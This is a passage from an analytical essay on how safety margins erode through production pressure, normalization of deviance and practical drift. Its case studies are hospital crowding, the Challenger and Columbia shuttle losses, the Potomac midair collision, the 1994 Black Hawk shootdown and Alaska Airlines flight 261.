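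Among the studies of pressure, the one by Kuntz and colleagues comes closest to locating a safety boundary. The bend in the death rate stayed between 92 and 93 per cent occupancy when they followed patients for 14 days, and when they allowed for doctors sending healthier patients home on busy days. They also criticize the method that Kc and Terwiesch used for deaths, which averages occupancy over a patient's whole stay. An average over two days varies more than an average over twenty, and patients who die tend to have short stays. Deaths therefore cluster at very high and very low average occupancy even if crowding does no harm, which can produce a false threshold.

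Kuntz and colleagues had no reliable count of usable beds, so they took each department's capacity to be the largest number of patients it had on any night. This can overstate occupancy. If a department with 50 beds never had more than 40 patients, a night with 37 patients counts as 92.5 per cent occupancy, although 13 beds are empty. They also had no daily staffing records, so they can't tell how much of the harm comes from too few nurses on the busiest days.

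Later research gives stronger support to the idea that crowding kills than to the figure. *The effect of time-varying capacity utilization on 14-day in-hospital mortality*, which covers 102 Swiss hospitals, treats the busiest 15 per cent of each hospital's year as dangerous rather than using a common threshold, and concludes that each hospital has its own. The researchers also tried nearby cut-offs, but a design that sorts days into busy and normal can't show whether risk climbs steadily or starts to rise faster at some point.

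Studies from the COVID-19 pandemic found quite different numbers. *Survival among people hospitalized with COVID-19 in Switzerland* reports that survival held steady until about 70 per cent of the country's intensive care beds were full, and then fell. Some of the difference may come from averaging, because some hospitals can be full when national occupancy is 70 per cent. In England, *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk* fitted a straight line, in which each rise in occupancy equal to total pre-pandemic capacity was associated with a 31 per cent higher risk of death.

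An older comparison of four hospitals (abstract on Stanford Health Care's website) found a clear link between workload and harm to patients at only one, which ran above 100 per cent occupancy for much of the year. Results at the other three varied and were mostly not statistically significant, as would be expected if workload increased harm only near full capacity.

Officials have set limits on bed occupancy anyway. *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* reports that the Royal College of Emergency Medicine gives 85 per cent as the level for safe and effective working, while the health service's own bodies give 92. Swedish guidelines allow 85 per cent for unplanned care and 95 for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*. This distinction fits the queue formula, since planned patients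 arrive more regularly. The article also points out that a bed count ignores how sick the patients are, how much nursing they need and how quickly they come and go. A single limit is therefore unlikely to suit all hospitals.

Hospitals could reduce deaths from crowding by sharing beds, without adding any. Kuntz and colleagues calculated that if German hospitals within about 30 kilometres of each other pooled their capacity, deaths attributed to crowding would fall by a third, from 78 to 51. The calculation leaves out the cost and risk of moving patients.

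### When hurried work becomes the standard

A busy month matters more if people don't return to their old way of working afterwards. Oliva and Sterman (2001) give a reason why they may not in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*. They fitted a mathematical model of service work to a lending centre of a large British bank, using its records, interviews and observation.

Suppose a loan centre handles 100 applications a day at an hour each, and has exactly 100 hours of staff time. For some weeks, 110 applications arrive each day. Staff can work overtime, but they also spend less time on each customer. Without overtime, each customer would get about 55 minutes. Few customers can tell that they got worse advice, and the manager sees productivity rising. At the new speed, 100 applications need only about 91 hours, so when somebody leaves, the manager doesn't hire a replacement. When demand falls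 back to 100, the centre no longer has enough staff to spend an hour on each customer. Employees also come to regard 55 minutes as normal.

In the fitted model, short mismatches between staff and demand led to permanently lower standards and lost revenue. This evidence comes from one model of one centre, where service to borrowers suffered. But the mechanism isn't specific to banks. It can occur wherever managers can count output but can't easily see quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of bonuses involves the same conditions, though here a busy period causes the decline without any bonus.

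### The law of stretched systems

Cook and Rasmussen open their paper with the *law of stretched systems*, which they credit to the organizational consultant Larry Hirschhorn: "every system always operates at its capacity". People soon use any improvement to the system to do more work.

At 90 per cent utilization, patients wait three hours for the scanner. If a technician makes it 10 per cent faster, the wait falls to about 82 minutes. If the hospital then books 10 per cent more patients, utilization returns to 90 per cent and the wait rises to 164 minutes. The hospital scans more patients but loses most of the reduction in waiting time, much as drivers may use safer brakes to drive harder.

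Cook and Rasmussen support the law by citing two earlier publications that Cook wrote with David Woods and others, and they offer no measurements. Taken literally, the law is false for the hospitals in these studies. In the German data, only 4 per cent of department-days were above the tipping point, and the highest occupancy that patients encountered averaged 79 per cent. The surgery unit and the porters whom Kc and Terwiesch studied ran at 78 and 76 per cent on average. The law could be defended on the ground that beds are the wrong thing to count, because a ward with a fifth of its beds empty often has no nurse to spare. But this defence makes the law hard to refute, since nearly every organization is short of something.

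A weaker version is more plausible, in which spare capacity tends to go to extra work where customers are waiting and somebody gains from serving them. American hospitals fit, because insurers generally pay a fixed sum per case, so a hospital that frees a bed early can earn a second fee by filling it. Fire stations don't, because there is no backlog of fires for a free crew to take on. A proper test would follow departments after they gained beds or staff, which none of these hospital studies did.

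The benefit of extra capacity depends on whether it stays spare. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more capacity would cost the German hospitals €30.4 million a year and save about 22 lives, assuming the number of patients stays the same. If the hospitals admitted 1 per cent more patients, occupancy would return to its old level and the benefit would disappear. They calculate that keeping the extra beds ready but staffing them only on days when occupancy is above the tipping point would save the same number of lives for €17.4 million. These beds should also be harder to fill with ordinary work, because they would have no nurses on other days.

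## Why past success hides the approach to the boundary

Rasmussen's courier treats 28 metres as a safe distance from the car ahead. One afternoon when she is running late, she lets the gap shrink to 24 metres and gets home without trouble, and the next time she is late, 24 metres feels ordinary. Cook and Rasmussen describe this shift in their paper on crowded hospitals, where they call the accepted limit the "marginal boundary". When people repeatedly cross it without an accident, they come to treat the further point as the limit. The courier's safety boundary is still at 21 metres, so she has given up more than half of her original margin, but her experience suggests that the old rule was too cautious.

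Pressure explains why she moved closer. The uneventful trips explain why she doesn't move back when the pressure eases.

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the same process inside organizations, which she calls *normalization of deviance*. When people repeatedly depart from a standard without disaster, the departure becomes the new standard. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

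### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first. The design did not allow for damage to the rings, so when engineers first found one eroded by the gas, it was a clear sign that the joint was not working as intended.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle, describes how NASA came to accept erosion in the booster joint. Engineers analysed the erosion and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. Before each launch, a Flight Readiness Review had to decide whether every known problem was safe to fly with. The review accepted the risk because of the analysis, and the shuttle returned safely. At the next review, engineers compared new erosion with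 the erosion on earlier flights rather than with the design, which allowed none. If the damage fell within the earlier range, they took it as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. If it was worse and the shuttle had still returned, they widened the range they considered normal, which the board compares to an elastic waistband. Alaska Airlines lengthened its maintenance intervals in similar steps before flight 261 crashed in 2000.

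NASA's records changed as the engineers' view of the joint changed. According to the board, the agency at one point gave the joint its most serious rating, Criticality 1, then downgraded it to a category for parts with a backup. In the month before Challenger's launch, the agency closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

A shuttle launch in January 1985 could have interrupted the process. The shuttle had stood on the pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the secondary one, blackening the putty between them. The joint had nearly failed. The engineers first saw this as a strong warning, but became less concerned after their analysis. They reasoned that the primary ring's erosion was within previous experience, the secondary ring was undamaged, and Florida was unlikely to be that cold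 again. They knew they needed data on how cold affects erosion, but nobody treated the work as urgent. A year later, on an even colder night, they still had no test results to show their managers.

### Whether the managers were gambling

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The commission thought NASA took growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". On this view, managers knew the booster joint might kill a crew and bet that it wouldn't.

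Vaughan rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. A player knows there is a bullet in the gun, whereas official analyses had led NASA's managers and engineers to believe the joint was safe. Nobody hid the erosion, and NASA did stop flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. The O-ring damage never looked like a clear threat. After a flight with a damaged ring, several flights would have little or no damage, so the engineers seemed to have understood and fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage occurred in circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Once minor erosion was frequent, people treated it as routine. Many parts of the shuttle had problems on every mission, so an anomaly did not stand out.

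In her explanation, production pressure limited what NASA found out, rather than giving it a motive to ignore danger. Congress and the White House had given NASA tight budgets and ambitious schedules, and the agency needed launches to secure its annual funding. It could delay launches for a fault that would obviously destroy the vehicle, but not for a long investigation of an ambiguous one that the vehicle seemed to be surviving. Its staff could sincerely believe that the joint was safe partly because they had never had time to test the belief.

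Vaughan's explanation also includes *structural secrecy*, the way an organization's structure hides the seriousness of problems from the people who oversee it. The readiness review had four levels and allowed anyone to challenge an assessment. But the upper levels depended on the project's own engineers for information, so four approvals rested largely on one analysis. NASA's internal safety staff relied on the agency for money and could not run independent tests, and its outside safety panel visited only occasionally. A mistake in the original analysis could therefore pass through all of these safeguards, even though they looked independent.

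The night before the Challenger launch is the hardest part for Vaughan to explain. Engineers objected to flying in the cold, and managers went ahead. A manager who overrules an engineer's warning isn't simply sharing a common belief. The Columbia board also notes that booster engineers had documented their growing concern, and that some of them disagreed with the official view in the months before the accident. Normalization explains well why the engineers had so little evidence to offer that night, but it explains less well why their managers wanted strong evidence of danger before they would delay. Feynman's comparison may be unfair to the early years of the programme but closer to the truth about that night.

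### Columbia and the foam

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.9 seconds after launch and struck the vehicle. The design allowed for neither foam strikes nor burnt O-rings. Yet foam may have come off on every mission, and on 10 per cent of the flights with usable pictures it had come off the ramp at the left side of the struts joining shuttle and tank.

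The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same sequence of damage, analysis, acceptance and safe return. It started even more easily because NASA had expected and budgeted to replace some of the shuttle's fragile heat tiles after each flight, so foam damage looked like routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit part of a booster, and managers gave the event a lower status than earlier losses from the ramp. They set a deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. Days after Columbia was lost, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam at a press conference and said, "We were comfortable with it."

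One of NASA's reforms after Challenger made it easier to overlook familiar problems. The agency began labeling anomalies within its experience "in-family" so that "out-of-family" ones would get more attention. Foam strikes came to be classed as in-family and so got less attention.

The second accident is good evidence that the pattern can recur in an organization where it has already led to an accident. It isn't an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the board's staff as a researcher and writer, and the board used her study of Challenger to look for parallels. Like Rasmussen's court reports, both investigations started from an accident, so they don't show how often NASA accepted an anomaly and no accident followed.

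### What 24 safe flights can show

Challenger was lost on the shuttle's twenty-fifth flight. The commission thought that the 24 successes before it had strengthened NASA's belief that the shuttle was ready for routine operation. To see how much those successes could justify, suppose that every flight had the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then

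(1 − p)²⁴

If the risk of losing a crew is 1 per cent on each flight, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent the chance is 29 per cent, and at 10 per cent it is still 8 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent when the risk reaches 11.7 per cent, which statisticians call the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. A record of 24 flights without a loss is therefore compatible, at that level of confidence, with losing a crew on nearly one flight in eight.

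The bound after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, or 12.5 per cent after 24 flights. To get it down to one in a thousand, NASA would have needed about 3,000 safe flights. The shuttles flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the programme had a 70 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so even a very dangerous vehicle could easily have had the same early record.

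Assuming that p never changes favours NASA, because only flights similar to the next one are strong evidence about its risk. If just four of the 24 had taken place in comparable conditions, the upper bound on p would be 53 per cent. None of the 24 had taken off in weather as cold as Challenger's. A long safe record is weak evidence about a drifting organization for the same reason, because many of the safe years came from an operating point it has since left.

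A safe return showed only that the shuttle had survived, but after almost every flight engineers could also see how deep the gas had burned into the rings and whether it had got past the first one. No shuttle had yet been lost, so they could not compare losses with launch temperature, but they could have compared ring damage with it. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley did so, using records from before the accident. They estimated that a joint had at least a 13 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at Challenger's launch temperature of 31°F, just below freezing, and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F reaches well beyond the data, but the lack of data for such cold was itself a reason to wait for a warmer day.

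### Near-misses that look like successes

People misread lucky escapes even when they are under no schedule pressure. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made doubtful decisions. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another and escaped failure by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one who failed.

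In another of their experiments, people controlling an imaginary Mars rover had to choose whether to drive through a storm that might wreck its wheels. Those who heard that earlier drives in such weather had ended well were more willing to go than those who hadn't, although both groups had the same estimate of the risk. This suggests that getting away with a risk makes it feel smaller, even to people who can still state the odds correctly. But the participants had nothing real to lose, and a single choice about a rover can't show how quickly an organization changes its standards.

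Sedlar and co-authors reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance in high-risk industries and identified conditions that include production pressure, workplace culture and the absence of bad consequences. These match Vaughan's account fairly closely. A qualitative review like this can gather the conditions people describe, but it can't measure how often a tolerated deviation ends in an accident.

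### The helicopter route beside Washington's airport

US aviation authorities collect far more data on close calls than the shuttle programme ever had. But on the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet over the Potomac River, half a mile from Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, counts it as the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

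The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path that follows the river's east bank at a maximum of 200 feet. Jets landing on the airport's runway 33 cross the same bank. The final report, NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains that nothing in the route's design kept helicopters and these jets apart, though the Army pilots interviewed generally believed that staying at or below 200 feet would. One had flown the route about 200 times but had met runway 33 traffic fewer than ten times. Whenever he came near that traffic's path, controllers had told him to wait, so his experience, though accurate, could not show what would happen without that instruction.

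Controllers using radar had to keep a helicopter and an airliner at least one and a half miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. They could drop that minimum if the helicopter's crew reported seeing the airliner and took responsibility for avoiding it, which is called visual separation. This kept traffic moving, and controllers got used to approving it as early as possible. An Army instructor said in an interview after the accident that he sometimes reported having the traffic in sight before he saw it, if he knew it was far away. The instructor on the accident flight replied so quickly that the NTSB thinks he had probably developed the same habit. Controllers then assumed the crew had identified the right aircraft and needed less help. The investigators call this a "drift in operating practices" and cite Vaughan and Rasmussen to explain it.

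The warning signs were in several databases, as the NTSB figures show:

| Record | What it contained | Why nobody acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar positions, October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 passes between airliners and helicopters within one nautical mile and 400 feet of height; 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet of height | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had no standard definition of "too close" and did not routinely track such passes |
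| Automated risk reports, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 encounters near the airport | Reviewers looked largely for broken rules and classed none as a near midair collision |
| Cockpit commands to climb or descend, April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month within ten nautical miles | The equipment withholds these commands below 900 feet, where the route and the landing path meet |
| Helicopter altitudes, January 2024 to January 2025 | 260 of 523 flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the limit at least once | The FAA did not use the data for this purpose, and the Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flights |

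Jana Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, reports that helicopter operators did not know when they had set off a warning in an airliner's cockpit. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The Army's reporting system had no record of near-misses in the area, and in November 2024 an inspection had rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant. The rate of cockpit commands at the airport was also reassuring, because it was below the national average.

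The shuttle calculation applies here too. In the 39 months of the radar study, the airport handled 944,179 commercial operations without a collision with a helicopter. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is compatible with an average rate as high as one collision about every 13 months. The 85 closest passes, roughly one per 11,000 operations, gave a better idea of how often luck or a pilot's eyesight was the last protection against a collision.

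Vaughan's model fits the controllers' habits better than it fits the organization's response. The controllers relied on visual separation every day, but they still saw the danger. A near miss in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet, in about the same place, had led tower controllers to form a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members remembered getting no explanation for the lack of action, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or government continuity. In 2022 the group suggested marking the crossing as a "hotspot" on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because the term applies to movements on the ground.

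Some people may also have withheld bad news, which Vaughan says did not happen at NASA. A former quality control specialist at the tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad", and that she faced retaliation for raising concerns.

Warnings had also become routine in the tower. An automatic alert for conflicting aircraft was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The investigators cite an earlier estimate that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance. When the alert sounded for the helicopter and the jet, the controller took about six seconds to respond, partly because he was talking to another helicopter's crew, and then asked the Army crew whether they could see the jet.

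These numbers are easier to interpret after the collision than before it. The radar counts do not show which crews were properly using visual separation, and many of the 15,214 passes may have been within the rules. An analyst who warned of the danger in 2023 would have had to argue from thousands of encounters that had all ended safely. The FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the collision and about twelve years after the tower's controllers first asked for the route to be moved.

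## How safeguards and rules decay without anyone noticing

The near misses over the Potomac were recorded in databases, but many safeguards decay without leaving a trace. Fire doors are heavy and slow people down, so workers wedge them open, which the course page *Rasmussen and practical drift* calls a common sight in industrial plants. This does no harm until there is a fire.

Rasmussen saw a basic problem with defence in depth. When several safeguards overlap, breaching one has no immediate visible effect because the others still prevent the accident, so the person who breached it learns only that the work went faster.

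### Three safeguards on one tank

Suppose a chemical plant has three safeguards against overfilling a tank. An operator watches the level, an alarm sounds if it gets too high, and an automatic valve then shuts off the flow. Each fails 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If the tank would overflow 100 times a year without any safeguards, the plant can expect an overflow about once in 10,000 years.

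Now suppose the operator takes on other duties, the plant tests the alarm less often, and the mechanics put off servicing the valve, until each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which means an overflow about every ten years. The risk has grown a thousandfold, yet the plant has a 61 per cent chance of getting through the next five years without an overflow.

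The operator's safe limit has moved too, as the courier's did when the garage put off changing her tyres. While the alarm and the valve were in good order, leaving the control panel during one filling carried a risk of one in 10,000. Now that they have decayed, the risk is one in 100, though nothing at the panel looks different.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes the safeguards fail independently. Rasmussen thought that the people whose decisions combine in an accident were very likely to be under the same competitive stress, so one budget cut may delay both the alarm test and the valve service. A single cause can also disable all three safeguards at once. If a power failure does this on one filling in 1,000, the plant will average at least one overflow per 1,000 fillings, however reliable each safeguard is otherwise.

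Managers who count alarms, and not just overflows, could notice the decay years before the tank overflows. If the operator's failure rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the alarm will go off about nine times a year instead of once.

### The helicopters over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were there to keep Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone, and controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, were responsible for both the fighters and the helicopters.

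Several safeguards should have prevented this. Fighters were supposed to search the zone before other aircraft entered it. Each helicopter carried equipment that identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. The controllers were supposed to keep track of friendly aircraft, and the fighter pilots had to identify a target by eye before firing. That morning the helicopters entered the zone before the search, using the wrong identification code for the zone and a different radio frequency from the fighters. The controllers did not warn the fighter pilots that friendly helicopters were nearby, and the pilots mistook them for Iraq's Soviet-built Hind helicopters.

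Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). He concluded that the people involved had behaved much as theory would predict, and he attributed what happened to *practical drift*, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

The people who write the rules for such an operation have to plan for the worst day, when every unit depends on what the others are doing minute by minute, so they write detailed rules for tight coordination. On most days the units hardly affect one another. The Army's helicopters carried passengers at low altitude while the fighters patrolled far above them, and each could do its job with little thought for the other. On such days a rule written for the worst day takes effort and brings no visible benefit, so each unit adjusts it to suit its own work. The helicopters often made only short trips into the zone, and their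 crews kept the code and frequency they had used on the way there. The controllers got used to paying them little attention. Nothing went wrong for nearly three years, and what Snook calls "unremarkable repetition" made these habits legitimate.

On 14 April the units suddenly depended on one another. Each had drifted away from the written rules but, in Snook's account, still expected the others to follow them. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly aircraft in a zone they had not yet searched, and the helicopter crews could assume that the controllers would tell the fighters about them. These beliefs were reasonable for anyone who had read the rules but never watched the other unit at work. Unlike the tank operator, who had no information about the other safeguards, the pilots had written information that was out of date.

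Joint training might have revealed the gap. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that the service's flights in support of UN peacekeeping had not required special training programmes and that briefings before each mission were enough. Leveson, Allen and Storey analysed the shootdown as a failure to control safety at each level of the organization. On their approach, the crews' adaptation matters less than the fact that no commander knew about it or acted on it.

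Departures from procedure can also be sensible, like those of the nuclear operators. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel describes the usual result as a "drift to success", in which people learn to handle situations that the rules did not foresee. Some rules should lapse. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, procedures often grow because managers add a check after every incident without telling staff why, and people who don't know what a check is for can't tell whether they can safely skip it.

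### The jackscrew on Alaska Airlines flight 261

In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a decay in which the written rules themselves changed. He calls this *drift into failure*, a slow, incremental movement of operations toward the edge of safety. His main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard.

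The front of the MD-83's horizontal tail is attached to a long vertical screw called a jackscrew. The screw turns inside a fixed nut, which moves the screw and the front of the tail up or down. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so it takes nearly all the wear. If its thread wears out, the tail can swing far outside its normal range and the pilots lose control. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean* (2003), about 90 per cent of the thread on flight 261's nut had worn away before the rest sheared off.

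To protect the nut, mechanics greased the screw to slow wear and occasionally measured the "end play", or looseness between screw and nut, to see how worn the nut was. The manufacturer allowed up to 0.040 inch of end play. The nut also had a second thread, but FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* points out that this gave no redundancy against wear, because poor greasing would wear down both threads.

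The NTSB's chronology gives the airline's intervals in flight hours. A dash means that it records no change.

| Date | Greasing | End-play check |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| March 1987 | 500 | – |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 (26 months) |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 (8 months) | about 9,550 (30 months) |
| April 2000, after the crash | 650 | 2,000 |

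Dekker writes that the greasing interval reached 1,000 hours in 1987, but according to the NTSB it fell to 500 hours that year. From that level, it grew fivefold over the next nine years.

Most of these extensions were by-products of larger changes. From 1988 mechanics greased the jackscrew at every eighth "A check", a routine package of maintenance tasks. When the airline lengthened the time between A checks from 125 flight hours to 150 and then to 200, the greasing interval lengthened with it. The end-play check belonged to a bigger package, the C check. Before lengthening the time between C checks in 1996, the airline reviewed the maintenance records of five of its 40 or so MD-80s. It found two other greasing tasks that should not wait longer and kept them on shorter schedules, but nobody considered the end-play check separately.

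Some of the growth in flight hours between end-play checks required no decision. After 1988 the airline scheduled C checks by months, with no limit on flight hours, and its aircraft were flying more each month. At the 1996 rate of about 318 hours a month, the old 26-month interval would have meant nearly 8,300 hours. More than half of the increase from 6,400 to 9,550 hours therefore came from busier aircraft.

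The airline's rules also allowed it to lengthen some maintenance intervals by up to 10 per cent at a time without the FAA's approval. Such a rule limits each extension but not the total, and eight extensions of 10 per cent would more than double an interval. The extensions to the jackscrew's maintenance intervals were larger, between 20 and 100 per cent, and the FAA accepted the long greasing interval of 1996.

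The airline had justified its 2,550-hour interval by pointing to the manufacturer's latest guidance, which allowed 3,600 hours. But the manufacturer had originally specified 300 to 350 hours, and later 600 to 900. The 3,600-hour figure came from an industry review that extended a whole package of tasks without analysing each one or considering the earlier recommendation. The design engineers did not know about the change. In 1984 the manufacturer had blamed several badly worn nuts on poor greasing, and in a 1991 letter it again urged airlines to grease every 600 hours. Alaska Airlines received the letter. Five years later, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator had all accepted a much longer interval that was not based on any analysis of the jackscrew itself.

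The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reports that some other airlines greased the jackscrew every 500 hours.

### Why each long interval looked safe

A well-greased nut loses about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it loses less than 0.01 inch in the 9,550 hours between end-play checks, so a nut that starts well within the limit will still be within it at the next check. Flight 261's nut wore about twelve times as fast on average after its last check in September 1997. Long gaps between checks were therefore safe only if the nut was well greased.

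Longer greasing intervals also made each missed greasing more dangerous. If a mechanic misses one greasing on a 700-hour schedule, the screw runs for 1,400 hours without fresh grease, compared with 5,100 hours on a 2,550-hour schedule. At the wear rate of flight 261's nut, that means about 0.06 inch of wear instead of 0.02. Frequent end-play checks might still catch this, but the airline had lengthened the interval between those checks in the same year as the greasing interval. Under the old 26-month interval, the aircraft's next check would have been due in November 1999, two months before the crash.

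The airline's records show that mechanics greased the screw on schedule, most recently in September 1999. Yet Dekker notes that the recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing then, and that it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. The mechanic responsible told investigators that the job took about an hour, whereas the manufacturer estimated 4.5 person-hours. When they asked how he knew when to stop pumping grease, he replied, "I don't." Mechanics at his base usually did this job outdoors in the evening, from the basket of a lift truck, even in the rain. Over time, the scheduled interval between greasings had lengthened, and the work had apparently departed from the written procedure.

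The end-play check of September 1997 nearly stopped the process. The first measurement was exactly 0.040 inch. An inspector planned to replace the nut, partly because nobody would check it again for about two years. The airline had no replacement in stock, and the order number on the plan was for a different aircraft model. Someone wrote in the shift log that the aircraft's Tuesday departure "looks doubtful". Three days after the first measurement, a lead mechanic crossed out the plan because 0.040 was within the limit, and asked for a recheck. All five new readings were about 0.033 inch, and the aircraft went back into service.

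The method was not accurate enough for such a fine distinction. NTSB investigators found that tools the airline had made for this check sometimes gave readings up to 0.005 inch lower than the manufacturer's tool, although the airline argues that the tool used in 1997 was the manufacturer's. Airlines also did not have to record readings within the limit, so they could lack the earlier readings that would show a nut was wearing unusually fast.

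Dekker argues that an incident-reporting system would not have helped, because mechanics don't report poor conditions they work in every night. An end-play check that would have been badly overdue by 1985 standards was on schedule in 1996. His conclusion that normal work, rather than incidents, precedes accidents in very safe industries goes too far, since the inspector did write down his concern in 1997, and thousands of recorded close encounters preceded the Potomac collision. But reports generally describe departures from the current standard, so they are a poor way to discover that the standard itself has changed.

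He also writes that the airline broke no rules when it extended the end-play interval. It was less careful when it switched to a new grease in December 1997. The change form lacked required signatures, and neither its current nor its former director of engineering could explain how the change had gone through. The NTSB tested the new grease, however, and ruled it out as a cause of the wear.

The evidence that maintenance intervals grew gradually, in steps that were each reasonable on their own, is strong because the dates and hours come from maintenance records, not from memories after the crash. The evidence that cost pressure drove the extensions is weaker. The logs of September 1997 show that staff wanted one aircraft back in service, but the chronology doesn't show how much money the longer intervals saved or whether anyone extended them for that reason. Only three jackscrews in the airline's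 fleet, including flight 261's, are known to have worn faster than expected, so the long intervals would have seemed justified to anyone looking at the others.

### The capability trap

Neglected maintenance can also increase the pressure that caused the neglect. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, call this a *capability trap*. People meet a production target by taking time away from maintenance and learning. Their equipment and skills then get worse, output falls, and they take even more time from maintenance to make up for it.

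Suppose a workshop has 100 staff-hours a week. It spends 20 on maintenance and 80 on production, and makes ten parts an hour, or 800 a week. The manager then moves ten hours a week from maintenance to production. Output rises to 900 parts a week because the machines are still in good condition. But with half the maintenance, the machines lose 2 per cent of their speed each week. After six weeks the workshop is back to about 800 parts a week, and after twelve it makes about 706.

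If the manager now restores the full 20 hours of maintenance, output falls at once to about 628, because the machines recover slowly and fewer people are making parts. If she cuts the last ten hours, output rises at once to about 785. Anyone judging her by this week's figures will prefer the cut, which does more damage. Output also keeps falling between her decisions, although the pressure on her hasn't changed. The economists' studies of injuries at firms and mines could not detect this kind of continuing decline.

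Repenning and Sterman argue that when output falls, managers tend to blame the workers rather than the process. If a manager concludes that the workers are lazy and pushes them harder, they skip maintenance and output goes up, which seems to prove her right. When output falls again, she concludes that they need even closer supervision. Over time, the workers also come to distrust her.

Repenning and Sterman developed this explanation from two improvement programmes in the electronic components division of a large US carmaker. They interviewed 56 people and examined company records. One programme tried to shorten the time that parts spent in the factories. The plants kept large stocks of half-finished parts so that when one machine broke down, the next could keep working. This slack also hid faults, because a machine could turn out many bad parts before anyone downstream used one. Whenever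 materials managers cut the stocks, shortages stopped the machines and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

One programme succeeded after a manufacturing division began measuring how much of a part's time in the factory was spent on useful work, which was often less than 1 per cent. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time a part spent in production fell from about 15 days to less than one. Quality and profit improved, and the division no longer needed two of its five planned new plants. The other programme, led by the same executive, tried to speed up product development and raise output by 50 per cent in two years, but it largely failed.

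Both programmes were under the same executive, so his leadership is less likely to explain the difference in their results. Repenning and Sterman attribute much of that difference to how long improvements take to show results. A factory that makes a part in days can see results within months, while a new product usually takes years to develop. But they chose the programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, conducted most of the interviews afterwards, and built their theory from the same cases it explains. The study also measured production time and quality, not accidents.

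The trap may be harder to escape in safety than it was in the car plants. A workshop that neglects its machines eventually makes fewer parts, and the manager can see the decline even if she misreads the cause. Alaska Airlines' aircraft carried just as many passengers with a dry jackscrew as with a greased one, so managers could not have seen the neglect in passenger numbers.

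## Mathematical models of drift

Alaska Airlines lengthened the greasing interval for its jackscrews in several steps, the last in 1996, and no single step looked dangerous. A push that seems trivial in any one month can use up a large safety margin if it continues. A simple model can show how long that takes and which kinds of correction prevent it.

### The margin as a random walk

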